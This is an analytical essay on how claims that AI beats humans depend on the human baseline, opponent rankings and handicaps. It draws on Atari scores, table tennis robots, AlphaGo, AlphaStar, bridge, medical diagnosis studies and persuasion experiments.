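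In Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the choice of human baseline determines whether an AI agent called Dreamer scores above or below human level. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a human tester. Dreamer scored 384 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, that is (384 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,330%. The same paper lists the human world record as 864. If the record replaces the tester's score, Dreamer gets (384 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7), or about 44%.

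Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, used human world records as a baseline for 58 games. On the usual scale, where a human tester's score is 100%, the median was about 4,400% for the world records and about 200% for Rainbow, a leading agent at the time. Papers could therefore call Rainbow superhuman, although it beat the world record in only two games. With the records set as 100%, its median was 4.2%.

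A world record is a demanding standard, and perhaps an unfair one, because it is the best result anyone has registered, whereas an agent's score is an average over many attempts. Some records also took several hours of play, while researchers usually stopped the agents after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues tested the effect of the time limit by retraining Rainbow under stricter rules. Its median score was 2.6% of the record with the limit and 2.8% without it, so the limit explains very little of the gap.

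Since then, agents have progressed faster against the standard human score than against the world records. *Agent57* (2020) introduced the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual set, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes another, MEME, that did so with far less training. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) counts 18 world records beaten by Agent57, 16 by MEME and 24 by its own agent, all fewer than half of the 57. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) describes an agent with a median human-normalised score of 1,146%. It scored more than 11 times as high as the tester in a typical game, yet beat only 22 of the 57 records.

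Counting broken records can understate an agent's performance. In the game Asterix, the *Learnable Behavior Control* agent averaged 999,999 points against a record of 1,000,000, which counts as a failure. Averaging across games can overstate performance. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculates that Agent57 averaged 126% of the world records, because huge scores in a few games outweighed the many games where it fell short of the record. Fan also argues that a superhuman agent should learn as quickly as people do. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, equivalent to almost 53 years of nonstop play.

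Researchers still use the old human scores. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) sets its 100% mark at a human reference score, as usual. Any fixed reference works for comparing one agent with another, and keeping the old one lets researchers compare new agents with those of ten years ago. It becomes a problem only when someone reads 200% as "twice as good as humans".

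Some newer tests use the human record as the baseline instead. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) has language models play video games as fast as possible and reports their times as a percentage of the human world record. This comparison still requires checking how the record was set. In Mario Kart 64, the record relies on a shortcut that skips most of the track, while all the models drove the whole track.

The tester's scores have also been given very different labels. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* calls them "professional-human" scores, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* lists them under "Gamer", Fan treats them as the human average, and Toromanoff and colleagues call them a "beginner" baseline. "Professional" accurately describes the tester's job, but the tester was hired to test games, not to set high scores.

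## What "expert", "elite", "professional" and "top-ranked" mean, and how to check them

Sport scientists have had as much trouble with labels as the Atari researchers. *Defining elite athletes* (Swann, Moran and Piggott, 2015) reviewed 91 psychology studies that described their athletes as elite or expert, and found eight kinds of definition. Some researchers meant Olympic champions, while others included university teams, regional competitors, golfers who averaged about ten over par, and basketball players with as little as 468 hours of practice. The non-expert group in some studies played at a higher standard than the elite group in others.

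"Expert" also has two meanings. It can mean one of the few exceptional performers in a field (the absolute sense) or anyone clearly better than the novices in the same study (the relative sense). A reader who takes "expert-level performance" in the absolute sense will overrate a system that matched experts only in the relative sense.

Swann and colleagues count years of experience and hours of training among the weakest criteria, because they measure the time people have put into a sport rather than how well they play it. Many people play tennis every week for decades without getting good. For the same reason, the average experience of Mercor's accountants is weak evidence of their skill.

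The review proposes judging athletes by the highest level at which they compete, their success at that level and, with half the weight, how long they have competed there. It also takes into account how strong the competition is within the athlete's country and worldwide. Each of these five things gets a score from 1 to 4:

eliteness = (level + success + experience/2) / 3 × (national competition + global competition) / 2

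An athlete who scores from 12 to 16 is "world-class elite", and one who scores 4 or less is "semi-elite", the lowest band. *Decision-making process in game sports*, a study of ten leading Swiss players, points out a flaw in the formula, which is that nobody can score more than 13.33 because experience counts only half. An athlete who gets 3 instead of 4 for either kind of competition can reach only 11.67, so she can't be rated world-class whatever she has won. The Swiss study corrected this by giving experience its full weight. The reasoning behind the second half of the formula is still sound, because a title is better evidence of skill when many strong players competed for it.

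McKay and colleagues proposed a simpler scale in 2022. *The Strength Training Research Paradox* reports that they had found particularly inconsistent use of "elite" across sport science, and that they sorted people into six tiers by training and results.

| Tier | Name | Typical member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sedentary | Does less than the recommended minimum of exercise |
| 1 | Recreationally active | Meets the World Health Organization's minimum |
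| 2 | Trained or developmental | Trains about three times a week and competes locally |
| 3 | Highly trained or national level | Competes nationally |
| 4 | Elite or international level | Competes internationally or in a top professional league |
| 5 | World class | Olympic or world championship finalist, or among the top-ranked |

*Accuracy of Resting Metabolic Rate Prediction Equations in Athletes* gives the criteria for the lower tiers, and *Salivary osmolality measured by MX3 hydration testing system demonstrates high reliability* gives those for the upper two. The second study tested 118 athletes supported by the Swedish Olympic Committee and placed only 34% of them in the world-class tier.

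The tiers still require judgement. *Rethinking elite sport as high-stakes work* reports "fair to substantial" agreement between different raters who apply them. *Benchmarking the Physical Performance Qualities in Women's Football* moved the best national leagues, such as England's, up to tier 4 because the scale undervalued their players, who may never have played for their country. Other definitions are much stricter. *Recommendations for Measurement and Management of an Elite Athlete* records that the United States Olympic Committee once reserved "elite" for athletes in the world's top eight.

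"Professional" describes how people earn their living. It usually implies a good standard, but Swann and colleagues point out that English football has professionals in four divisions, and the gap between the first and the fourth is large.

### How to check a rank

"Ranked" and "top-ranked" at least imply a list that readers can check. The significance of a rank depends on the list, its date, the division, whether the rank is the player's best or current one, the size and strength of the field, and whether the list covers the task being tested. The opponents of Ace, a table tennis robot from the Japanese company Sony, illustrate most of these checks, because Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives their best and current world rankings.

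One of them, Miyuu Kihara, was "World No. 26 in women's singles" in April 2026. That description gives the list, the division and the event, and the post supplies the date. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* calls her a top 25 player. World rankings change often, so both descriptions may have been correct on different days, but a reader can check only the one with a date.

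Another opponent, Shiomi, was ranked first in the world among players under 21 in December 2020. Her best senior ranking was 32nd, in March 2018, and she is no longer ranked. A headline calling her a "former world No. 1" would be true but would mislead almost every reader.

A peak ranking can greatly overstate how good a player was on the day of the test. A current ranking can understate it, because a strong player who enters few tournaments drops down the list or off it. Reporting both is best. Miu Hirano, the most famous of Ace's opponents, ranked fifth in July 2017 and 31st in April 2026.

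Hirano has also won two Olympic silver medals, both in the women's team event. She placed fifth in singles at the 2024 Games and is currently ranked 282nd in women's doubles. Her singles record is the relevant one because she played Ace at singles. In August 2026 a humanoid robot played a singles match in Beijing against Zheng Jie, whom Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) calls a "former tennis champion". Zheng won her best-known titles 20 years earlier, in doubles at the Australian Open and Wimbledon.

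Sometimes a famous player isn't competing. On the same day, another robot exchanged table tennis shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in an opening-ceremony showcase. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) accurately describes this as a rally. Players who are keeping a rally going aren't trying to beat each other, so Ding's Olympic title doesn't support a claim about how well the robot plays.

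Ranking 50th is much more impressive on a list of 5,000 players than on a list of 60. The strength of the field matters too, and a title such as "Olympian" may not show either its size or its strength. Swann and colleagues give the example of Michael Phelps and "Eric the Eel" of Equatorial Guinea, who both swam for their countries at the Olympics. Phelps had to beat some of the fastest swimmers in the world just to make the American team.

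### A ladder of opponents: DeepMind's table tennis robot

Where no ranking exists, researchers can grade the players themselves. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind robot, an arm on rails that holds a paddle, against people. First, 59 volunteers played against a professional coach, who rated each as beginner, intermediate, advanced or "advanced+". The team then invited 29 players from across these levels to play a three-game match against the robot.

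| Level | Typical background | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Less than a year's experience, plays less than monthly | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | More than a year, plays at least weekly, little or no coaching | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and advanced+ | More than three years, with coaching | 0% | 34% |

Results against players of several levels are much more informative than a single result. The robot beat every beginner, won about half its matches against intermediate players and lost to everyone above them, so its level was intermediate. D'Ambrosio and colleagues call this "solidly amateur human-level performance", but the paper's title omits "amateur", the most important word in the claim.

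The robot won 13 of its 29 matches, or 45%, but that total depends heavily on whom the researchers invited. The percentages in the table fit a group of seven beginners, 11 intermediate players and 11 players at the two higher levels. If the group had instead included 11 beginners, 11 intermediate players and seven at the higher levels, the robot would have been expected to win 17 matches, or 59%, with the same win rate at each level.

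Each volunteer also filled in a questionnaire about their experience, which the coach did not see before grading them, and the answers differed clearly between the four groups. This supports the grades, which an outsider might otherwise doubt because the coach co-wrote the paper, refereed the matches and may have known some players from the local club. Ratings from a table tennis association would have been even better, because readers could have compared these players with others elsewhere.

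Stronger opponents also find faults that weaker ones miss. The robot struggled with underspin, which keeps the ball low after it bounces. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments on the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won. Beginners mostly tried simple plans, such as hitting straight at the robot. A test against beginners alone would have revealed very little of this weakness.

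The levels apply to a modified form of the game. The robot could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could win or lose a point on the serve. In a further test with five players, points won or lost on the serve counted when it was the human's turn to serve, and the robot beat only the beginner. D'Ambrosio and colleagues conclude that it returned serves at about a beginner's level.

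### Ace and the players whom Sony called elite

Two years later, Sony AI reported a far stronger robot, Ace. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes Ace as "competitive with elite human table tennis players". The matches took place in April 2025. According to *Robotics* (2026), a Nature Asia press release for the journal, the five elite players each had more than ten years of active experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. The two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, played in Japan's professional league. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both matches against the professionals, taking one game from one of them.

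Sony's definition of elite therefore relies on years and hours, which Swann and colleagues consider weak evidence. Twenty hours a week for ten years is about 10,000 hours, which shows serious commitment but not how good the players became. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that the elite players had taken part in regional or national championships in Japan, which is more useful evidence.

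On McKay's scale, these players would probably be in tier 3, "highly trained", or just below it. The two professionals, who played in a top league, would be in tier 4, the first that counts as elite. By that measure, Ace beat most of the players just below elite level and lost to both elite players. The scale may slightly underrate the players below elite level, because Japan is one of the strongest table tennis countries and someone who competes only nationally there could well beat an international player from a weaker country. The football reviewers found the same problem with the scale.

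Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, names all seven players, labels each as elite or professional, and gives the date of the first meeting with the robot for five of them. Readers can at least look these players up, unlike the curling robot's unnamed opponents.

At least one report of the results confused games with matches. A table tennis match consists of several games, usually to 11 points each, and the player who wins most of them wins the match. SlashGear correctly reports that Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals. Bezmalinović, in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, a report for the German site heise, writes that Ace won "one out of seven matches" against professionals. Ace played only two matches against them and lost both. The error credits Ace with a win over a professional, which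 it did not achieve until December 2025, and adds four defeats.

Games and matches are easy to confuse. Sony AI writes that Ace "won our first game against a professional player" in December 2025, but Ace had already won a game against one in April, so the post presumably means its first match.

Some coverage of Ace overstated the results published in *Nature*. Popular Science's article is titled *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, but it reports that Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) credits the published research with a system capable of "beating elite university and professional table tennis players", though Ace beat no professionals in the matches reported in the paper. By the time these articles appeared, Ace had improved a great deal and had beaten several professionals, so their claims described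 the robot more accurately than the published results.

### Reading Sony's results table

In June 2026 Sony AI published the results of 24 more matches, which Ace had played against eight professionals between February and April. Each match was the best of three games. Sorted by opponent, the results look like this:

| Opponent | World list | Best ranking | Current ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
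|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's | 5 (2017) | 31 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Kihara | Women's | 13 (2022) | 26 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Shiomi | Women's | 32 (2018) | None | 5 of 6 | No |
| Nagao | Women's | 195 (2017) | None | 3 of 3 | No |
| Ryuzaki | Men's | 99 (2017) | None | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Okano | Men's | 179 (2026) | 193 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Igarashi | Men's | 211 (2026) | 223 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Ono | Men's | 296 (2025) | 357 | 0 of 3 | No |

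Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, or 71%. It won 13 of 14 against women but four of ten against men. As with DeepMind's robot, the overall win rate depends on how many opponents of each kind the company invited.

Ace beat the world's number 26 three times and lost three times to the world's number 357. These results make sense because the two players, Kihara and Ono, are ranked on separate men's and women's lists, so their positions can't be compared directly. Readers need to know whether a ranking comes from the men's or women's list.

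Even within the men's list, the results don't follow the rankings. Ono's best ranking was the lowest of the eight, but he did not lose a game. Okano, more than 100 places above him, lost both his matches, one by 11–0 and 11–3. Ono's style may have suited him against a robot, or the difference may be luck, since neither man played more than three matches.

Two statements in Sony's post conflict with the table. The introduction mentions wins against "seven ranked professionals", but three of the seven (Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki) have no current ranking and reached their best positions in 2017 or 2018. The post later says, more carefully, that the players have a "current or recent" ranking. It also says that licensed umpires officiated all the matches, but a note under the table says that some were internal assessments without external umpires. In the table, this applies to 14 of the 24 matches.

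Ace did not do much better without external umpires, so their absence from some matches is less of a concern. It won 7 of 10 matches with them and 10 of 14 without. Against men, it won two of five in both cases. Against women, it won all five with external umpires and eight of nine without. External umpires also refereed the most impressive wins in the table, two over Hirano and three over Kihara.

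Four games ended 11–10, which the usual international rules do not allow because a player has to win by two points. So "official competition rules" here presumably means those of the Japanese professional league, which Nature Asia names as the rules for the earlier matches.

Sony asked Hirano how high the robot might rank. She thought it could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. Her opinion deserves weight, since she has been in the women's top ten and had just lost to the robot twice. But the table supports one half of her estimate more than the other.

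Ace lost one of 14 matches against women, and beat two players in the current top 35 without losing more than one game. That is consistent with a place in the women's top ten, although Ace had not played anyone who was in the top ten at the time. The estimate of 50th among men looks generous. Ace lost six of ten matches against four men who had never ranked above 99th, and a player ranked 50th should usually beat such opponents. Still, ten matches are too few to rule out her estimate.

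Several headlines could cite these results, with very different degrees of support:

| Possible headline | What the results support |
|---|---|
| "Robot beats two women ranked in the world's top 35" | Fully supported, with external umpires |
| "Robot beats Olympic silver medallist" | True, but she won the medals in team events |
| "Robot beats former world No. 5" | True, but she held that position nine years ago |
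| "Robot consistently beats professionals" | Supported for the women, not for the men |
| "Robot beats the world's best players" | Not supported, because no opponent was in the current top 25 |

None of these opponents would currently count as elite under the US Olympic Committee's old top-eight standard, but most or all would under McKay's.

Sony deserves credit for publishing the scores, the dates and both best and current rankings, which let readers make this kind of check and correct the company's own summary. In its April announcement, Sony AI (2026) said only that Ace had "defeated all three players at least once" in matches against new professionals in March. That was true, but the June table shows that Ace lost three of those eight matches. The table also includes Ono's three wins on 4 March, in an internal test that Sony could have kept private.

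### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played increasingly strong human opponents. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's number one, 3–0.

Fan was a professional who had won the European championship three years in a row. But nearly all the strongest Go players come from China, South Korea and Japan, and an unofficial world rating list placed Fan hundreds of places below the leaders. The title "European champion" can therefore mislead readers, because it doesn't imply a place near the top of the world in Go, as it would in football. Swann and colleagues account for this by scoring the strength of the competition separately from an athlete's success in it.

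Lee had won 18 international titles and was widely considered the best player of the previous decade, but by 2016 Ke had overtaken him on the unofficial list. In beating Lee, AlphaGo beat one of the greatest players in history, who was still among the strongest in the world, but only the match against Ke supports the claim that it beat the current number one.

Fan was still a reasonable first opponent. If the program had started with the champion and lost 5–0, the result would have shown that it was weaker, but not by how much. A one-sided win is just as vague. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of games, and would win five in a row about 62% of the time. With an 800-point advantage, the chance of five straight wins is about 95%, so a 5–0 result is weak evidence of which gap is the true one. Close contests are more informative, and researchers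 can find them by starting with weaker opponents and moving to stronger ones.

Strong opponents also help developers improve a system, if it is good enough to challenge them. Sony AI explains that Ace has to play progressively stronger people to collect data on how they play. Project lead Peter Dürr recounts in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* that the team's simulation overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, which the team discovered only when opponents began to hit the ball hard enough.

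The drawback of climbing in this way is that the system changes between opponents. Lee, who knew how AlphaGo had played against Fan, predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he faced a version with five more months of development. Ace was also stronger in 2026 than when it lost to Ando and Sone. DeepMind's table tennis robot, by contrast, began every match with the same settings, so its results at different levels all come from the same machine. A record like AlphaGo's or Ace's is good evidence of progress, but its wins and losses can't be combined into a single measure of strength, and only results against the latest opponents can support a claim about the latest version.

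## Handicaps: rules, tools, speed and preparation on each side

A ranking measures how well a player does under a game's normal rules. Contests between people and machines rarely follow those rules exactly. For example, the Korean women curled without sweeping, and Kasparov could not study Deep Blue's games. Handicaps like these can change who wins, so anyone who designs or judges a comparison has to identify the handicaps on both sides and work out how much they affect the result.

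### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues start from the idea, common in sport, that a contest is unfair if it substantially favours one side because of something that should not affect the game. Chess would be unfair if stronger people got extra pieces, but it is fair for the strongest person to win at weightlifting. They then list seven ways a contest between a person and a program can be unfair.

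| Kind of fairness | What it compares | Example of an unfair contest |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can see | A program receives a list of every object's position, while a person has to look at a screen |
| Output | What each side can do, and how fast | A program issues commands directly, while a person has to use a mouse |
| Experience | Time spent playing | The Atari agent Agent57 trained for the equivalent of almost 53 years, and the human tester for about two hours a game |
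| Knowledge | Information that others have compiled | A chess program looks up openings in a database, while its opponent has to remember them |
| Compute | Calculating power | A program tries out millions of positions, while a person may not even use a spare board |
| Psychological | Effects of emotion and tiredness | A person gets nervous in the deciding game, and a program does not |
| Common-sense | Knowledge of everyday life | A person guesses at once that coins are worth collecting and fire is dangerous, while a program has to find out by trial and error |

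When Canaan and colleagues wrote in 2019, common sense gave people a large advantage over AI. That advantage is now smaller, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about everyday things such as coins and fire.

Competitions between people mostly regulate what competitors can see and do, for example with weight divisions and bans on certain drugs, and treat other differences as skill. Spectators admire a player who has memorised more openings or stays calm under pressure, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

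Whether an AI can physically make its own moves affects the fairness of a match only in some games. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones on the board, but giving it a camera and a robotic arm would not have made it a better Go player or the match any fairer. In curling and table tennis, by contrast, moving the stone or the ball is most of the difficulty.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that there is "no completely fair way" to compare people and AI at a game. A machine that matched people on all seven counts would have to be more or less human, with a human body and a human past. Equipping the person instead also fails. If a program may calculate ahead, perhaps its opponent should have spare boards to try out moves, then a database of openings, and eventually a chess program of her own, so that the program is effectively playing itself. Removing everything that looks like "mere calculation"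 from the machine would leave nothing to test.

Some purists argue that a program should play a video game only from the images on the screen, and perhaps even with a robotic hand on the controller. Canaan and colleagues reply that this requirement would have held up research on strategy until other researchers had solved computer vision. They add that seemingly unfair advantages in a game, such as acting many times a minute or drawing on vast amounts of information, could be extremely useful in real work.

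This is a good reply when the claim is about usefulness, since a hospital that buys software to read scans at night benefits from the software not getting tired. But a program that wins by clicking faster has not shown that it has better ideas, so the reply is poor when the claim is about skill. Cost can also matter more at work than in a game. Canaan and colleagues point out that a "super-human" system is an impractical replacement for a person if running it costs several times that person's salary.

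### AlphaStar and the moving camera

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time. Each player commands one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different tactics. In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in private matches. MaNa then beat a new version of the program live.

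TLO was handicapped because he had to play a race that was not his own. AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, and PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players* notes that TLO was a Zerg professional. MaNa specialised in Protoss, so his five losses are much better evidence of AlphaStar's strength.

Both men also saw only part of the map at a time and had to move the camera to look elsewhere. In the private matches, AlphaStar saw the whole map at once, except for areas that the game hides from any player with no units nearby. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, compares this to zooming out as far as possible and distinguishes it from a cheat that reveals hidden areas. The wider view was still a considerable help, because a person watching a battle can easily miss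 an attack on the other side of the map.

AlphaStar's speed is harder to judge. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes DeepMind's figure of around 280 actions per minute, significantly fewer than the professionals made, and the company's admission that AlphaStar's actions may have been more precise. An average over a whole game is also a poor measure of speed during the few seconds of fighting that can decide it. According to Canaan and colleagues, the main criticism of AlphaStar was that it was too efficient at controlling many units at once.

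For the live game against MaNa, DeepMind used a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera as a person does, and it lost. The camera was not the only difference from the earlier games, although Rock Paper Shotgun attributed the loss to the removal of one of AlphaStar's superhuman advantages. Packt Hub quotes DeepMind's statement that the new version had trained for only seven days and was "almost as strong" as the version with the full view, with a rating above 7,000 on the company's internal scale. MaNa had also gained experience from five games against earlier versions, and either side might have won a single game by chance.

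DeepMind's internal ratings come closer to a proper test of the camera's effect, because they compare the two kinds of program against the same opponents. But those opponents were other versions of AlphaStar, which may not have exploited a limited view as a professional would. A better experiment would train both kinds of program for the same time and have each play many games against professionals who had never faced either.

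The community site's headline combined the two sets of results as 10–1. One reader commented that it would be more appropriate to list them separately, as 10–0 for the version with the full view and 0–1 for the version with the camera. The reader was right, because no single version played all 11 games.

By October 2019 DeepMind had removed most of these handicaps. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a version that played all three races, used the camera and had a limit on its actions, which the company set with TLO. It played anonymously on the game's public server, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top league.

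The limit was 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Each could count as up to three actions on the game's own counter, so the limit allowed almost 800 a minute by that count. It therefore did little to lower an average of 280 a minute, but it did restrain short bursts. TLO thought the new version "doesn't feel superhuman" and called its play very fair, though he had helped choose the restrictions. MaNa could still spot some of its weaknesses.

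The human baseline changed along with the move to fairer conditions. In January AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, whereas in October it outranked nearly all of a mostly amateur population. DeepMind had changed the program, the rules and the opponents, so comparing the two results can't show how much the whole-map view had helped. Playing anonymously prevented opponents from becoming nervous or careless about facing a famous machine, but it also kept them from studying its habits.

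### NooK and the missing half of bridge

A contest can treat both sides alike and still leave out much of the game. In March 2022 the French company NukkAI tested its bridge program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. Bridge begins with an auction, in which two pairs of players bid for the right to set a target number of tricks. One player from the winning pair, the declarer, then tries to reach the target by playing her own cards and her partner's, while the other pair tries to stop her.

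NooK and the champions played only as declarer and did not have to bid or defend. On each deal, the champion and NooK separately played the same cards against the same pair of robot defenders, and the organisers compared their scores. NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets of ten deals, or 84%.

Using identical cards was a good decision because it removed most of the luck. But NooK did not have to bid, which is how partners exchange information in the auction, or defend, which requires partners to work together without seeing each other's cards. The champions also played against robots, which were weaker than expert human defenders and probably had different habits. If NooK had practised against similar robots, it had an advantage in experience as well.

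NooK outplayed world champions as declarer against robots, but nobody tested its bidding or defence. The result therefore doesn't support a headline saying that NooK beat them at bridge.

### Doctors without books or colleagues

The same problem arises in tests of professional work, where people can normally consult reference books, search engines and other people. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested doctors and AI systems on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or system could then ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answered the questions, and another model judged the diagnosis.

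The 21 doctors came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading theory and another of whom tries to save money.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
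| Most accurate doctor | 41% | Not given |
| OpenAI's o3, without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, limited budget | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The systems' figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' figures cover only the 56 most recent. This did not inflate the gap, because the systems tended to do better on those 56.

The doctors were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced Microsoft's results, adds that they could not consult colleagues or textbooks either. The AI systems were formally under the same restriction, since they could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. But the rule hurt the doctors more, because a language model has already been trained on a great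 deal of medical writing, whereas a family doctor who meets a rare tumour would normally look it up.

Nori and colleagues had sensible reasons for the ban. The cases are available online, so the doctors could have found the answers by searching. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the researchers might have ended up comparing AI with AI. They wanted to measure the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". King and Nori similarly defend the ban as allowing a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

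These reasons support a ban on search engines more than a ban on textbooks and colleagues. A colleague who had not read the case could not have given away the answer. Nori and colleagues admit that doctors can use all these resources in practice, and call their human results a "first-order approximation".

The ban was one of several handicaps. All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The journal chooses its cases because they are hard and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often a system diagnoses disease in a healthy person.

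Letting Microsoft's doctors use references would probably have closed only a small part of the gap. McDuff and colleagues, a Google team, gave 20 doctors 302 cases from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Without help, the doctors listed the right diagnosis in roughly a third of cases. With search engines and their usual references, they did so in 44%, while Google's model managed 59% without any help. References therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between the doctors and the model. That fraction may not apply to Microsoft's study, because Google's model was much older than o3 and the task was easier. But an improvement of about ten points would still leave Microsoft's doctors far behind.

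The gap can be much smaller when doctors have their usual tools and the cases are less unusual. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a trial in which doctors with conventional resources scored 75% on average and AI alone scored 87%. Doctors who also consulted the AI scored 85% if they did so before forming their own opinion and 82% if they did so afterward.

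In another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors information about real emergency patients. According to the magazine Reason, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases at triage, when the least information is available, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the doctors. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

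The models lead in all these studies, but their margin ranges from 12 to more than 60 percentage points. The claim that AI is "four times as accurate as doctors" comes from the study with some of the hardest cases and the strictest ban.

There is a case for testing people under artificial conditions. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, but compares them to licensing exams, which also isolate complex reasoning. The comparison is fair, because doctors sit their exams without colleagues and the results still have value. However, conclusions from such studies should be about unaided reasoning, not medical care.

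### The *JAMA* essay and the American Medical Association

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also expect AI alone to do better at such tasks than doctors working with AI.

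The essay is an opinion piece, as Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes it, though some coverage called it a study. It contains no new experiment and relies on other people's, including Microsoft's. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions that the doctors in the Microsoft experiment had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. It also lists the essay's own caveats, including that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations and that a few recent studies still found doctors equal to AI or better.

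John Whyte heads the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, reports his complaint that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments. Whyte cited research from February in which most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from chatbots. He also objected to what the tests leave out, telling Axios that he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine.

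The point about patients is the strongest of these, because the simulations remove a difficulty that the AI would face with real patients. In Microsoft's study, the model that stood in for the patient answered precisely and in clinical language. A frightened person with chest pain may forget to mention a drug he takes or describe the pain badly. Doctors have years of practice at dealing with this, so a simulation with an ideal patient leaves out one of their skills, much as the bridge contest left out the auction.

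The point about blinding applies to some studies but not to the one in *Science*, whose graders did not know which answers came from the model. The objection that medicine is more than diagnosis limits what follows from the essay's claims about particular tasks but does not contradict them.

Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a company that Neal Khosla runs, and the AMA exists to promote the interests of doctors. Readers can correct for these interests by checking each study's conditions, which do not depend on who cites it.

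No trial has compared an unsupervised AI system with doctors who have all their normal resources in treating similar real patients. According to the essay, rules on liability, regulation and payment make such trials difficult.

### Slowing the machine down: the persuasion experiments

Researchers can also use handicaps to test why a system wins. If they suspect that a particular advantage is responsible, they can remove it and see whether the system still wins.

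*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant chatted by text about a British policy issue with either a human persuader or a language model, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or a model.

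The experts included debaters who had competed in world championships. They chose their issues, did research in advance, held about five practice conversations each and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI still moved opinions 6.0 points more than they did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

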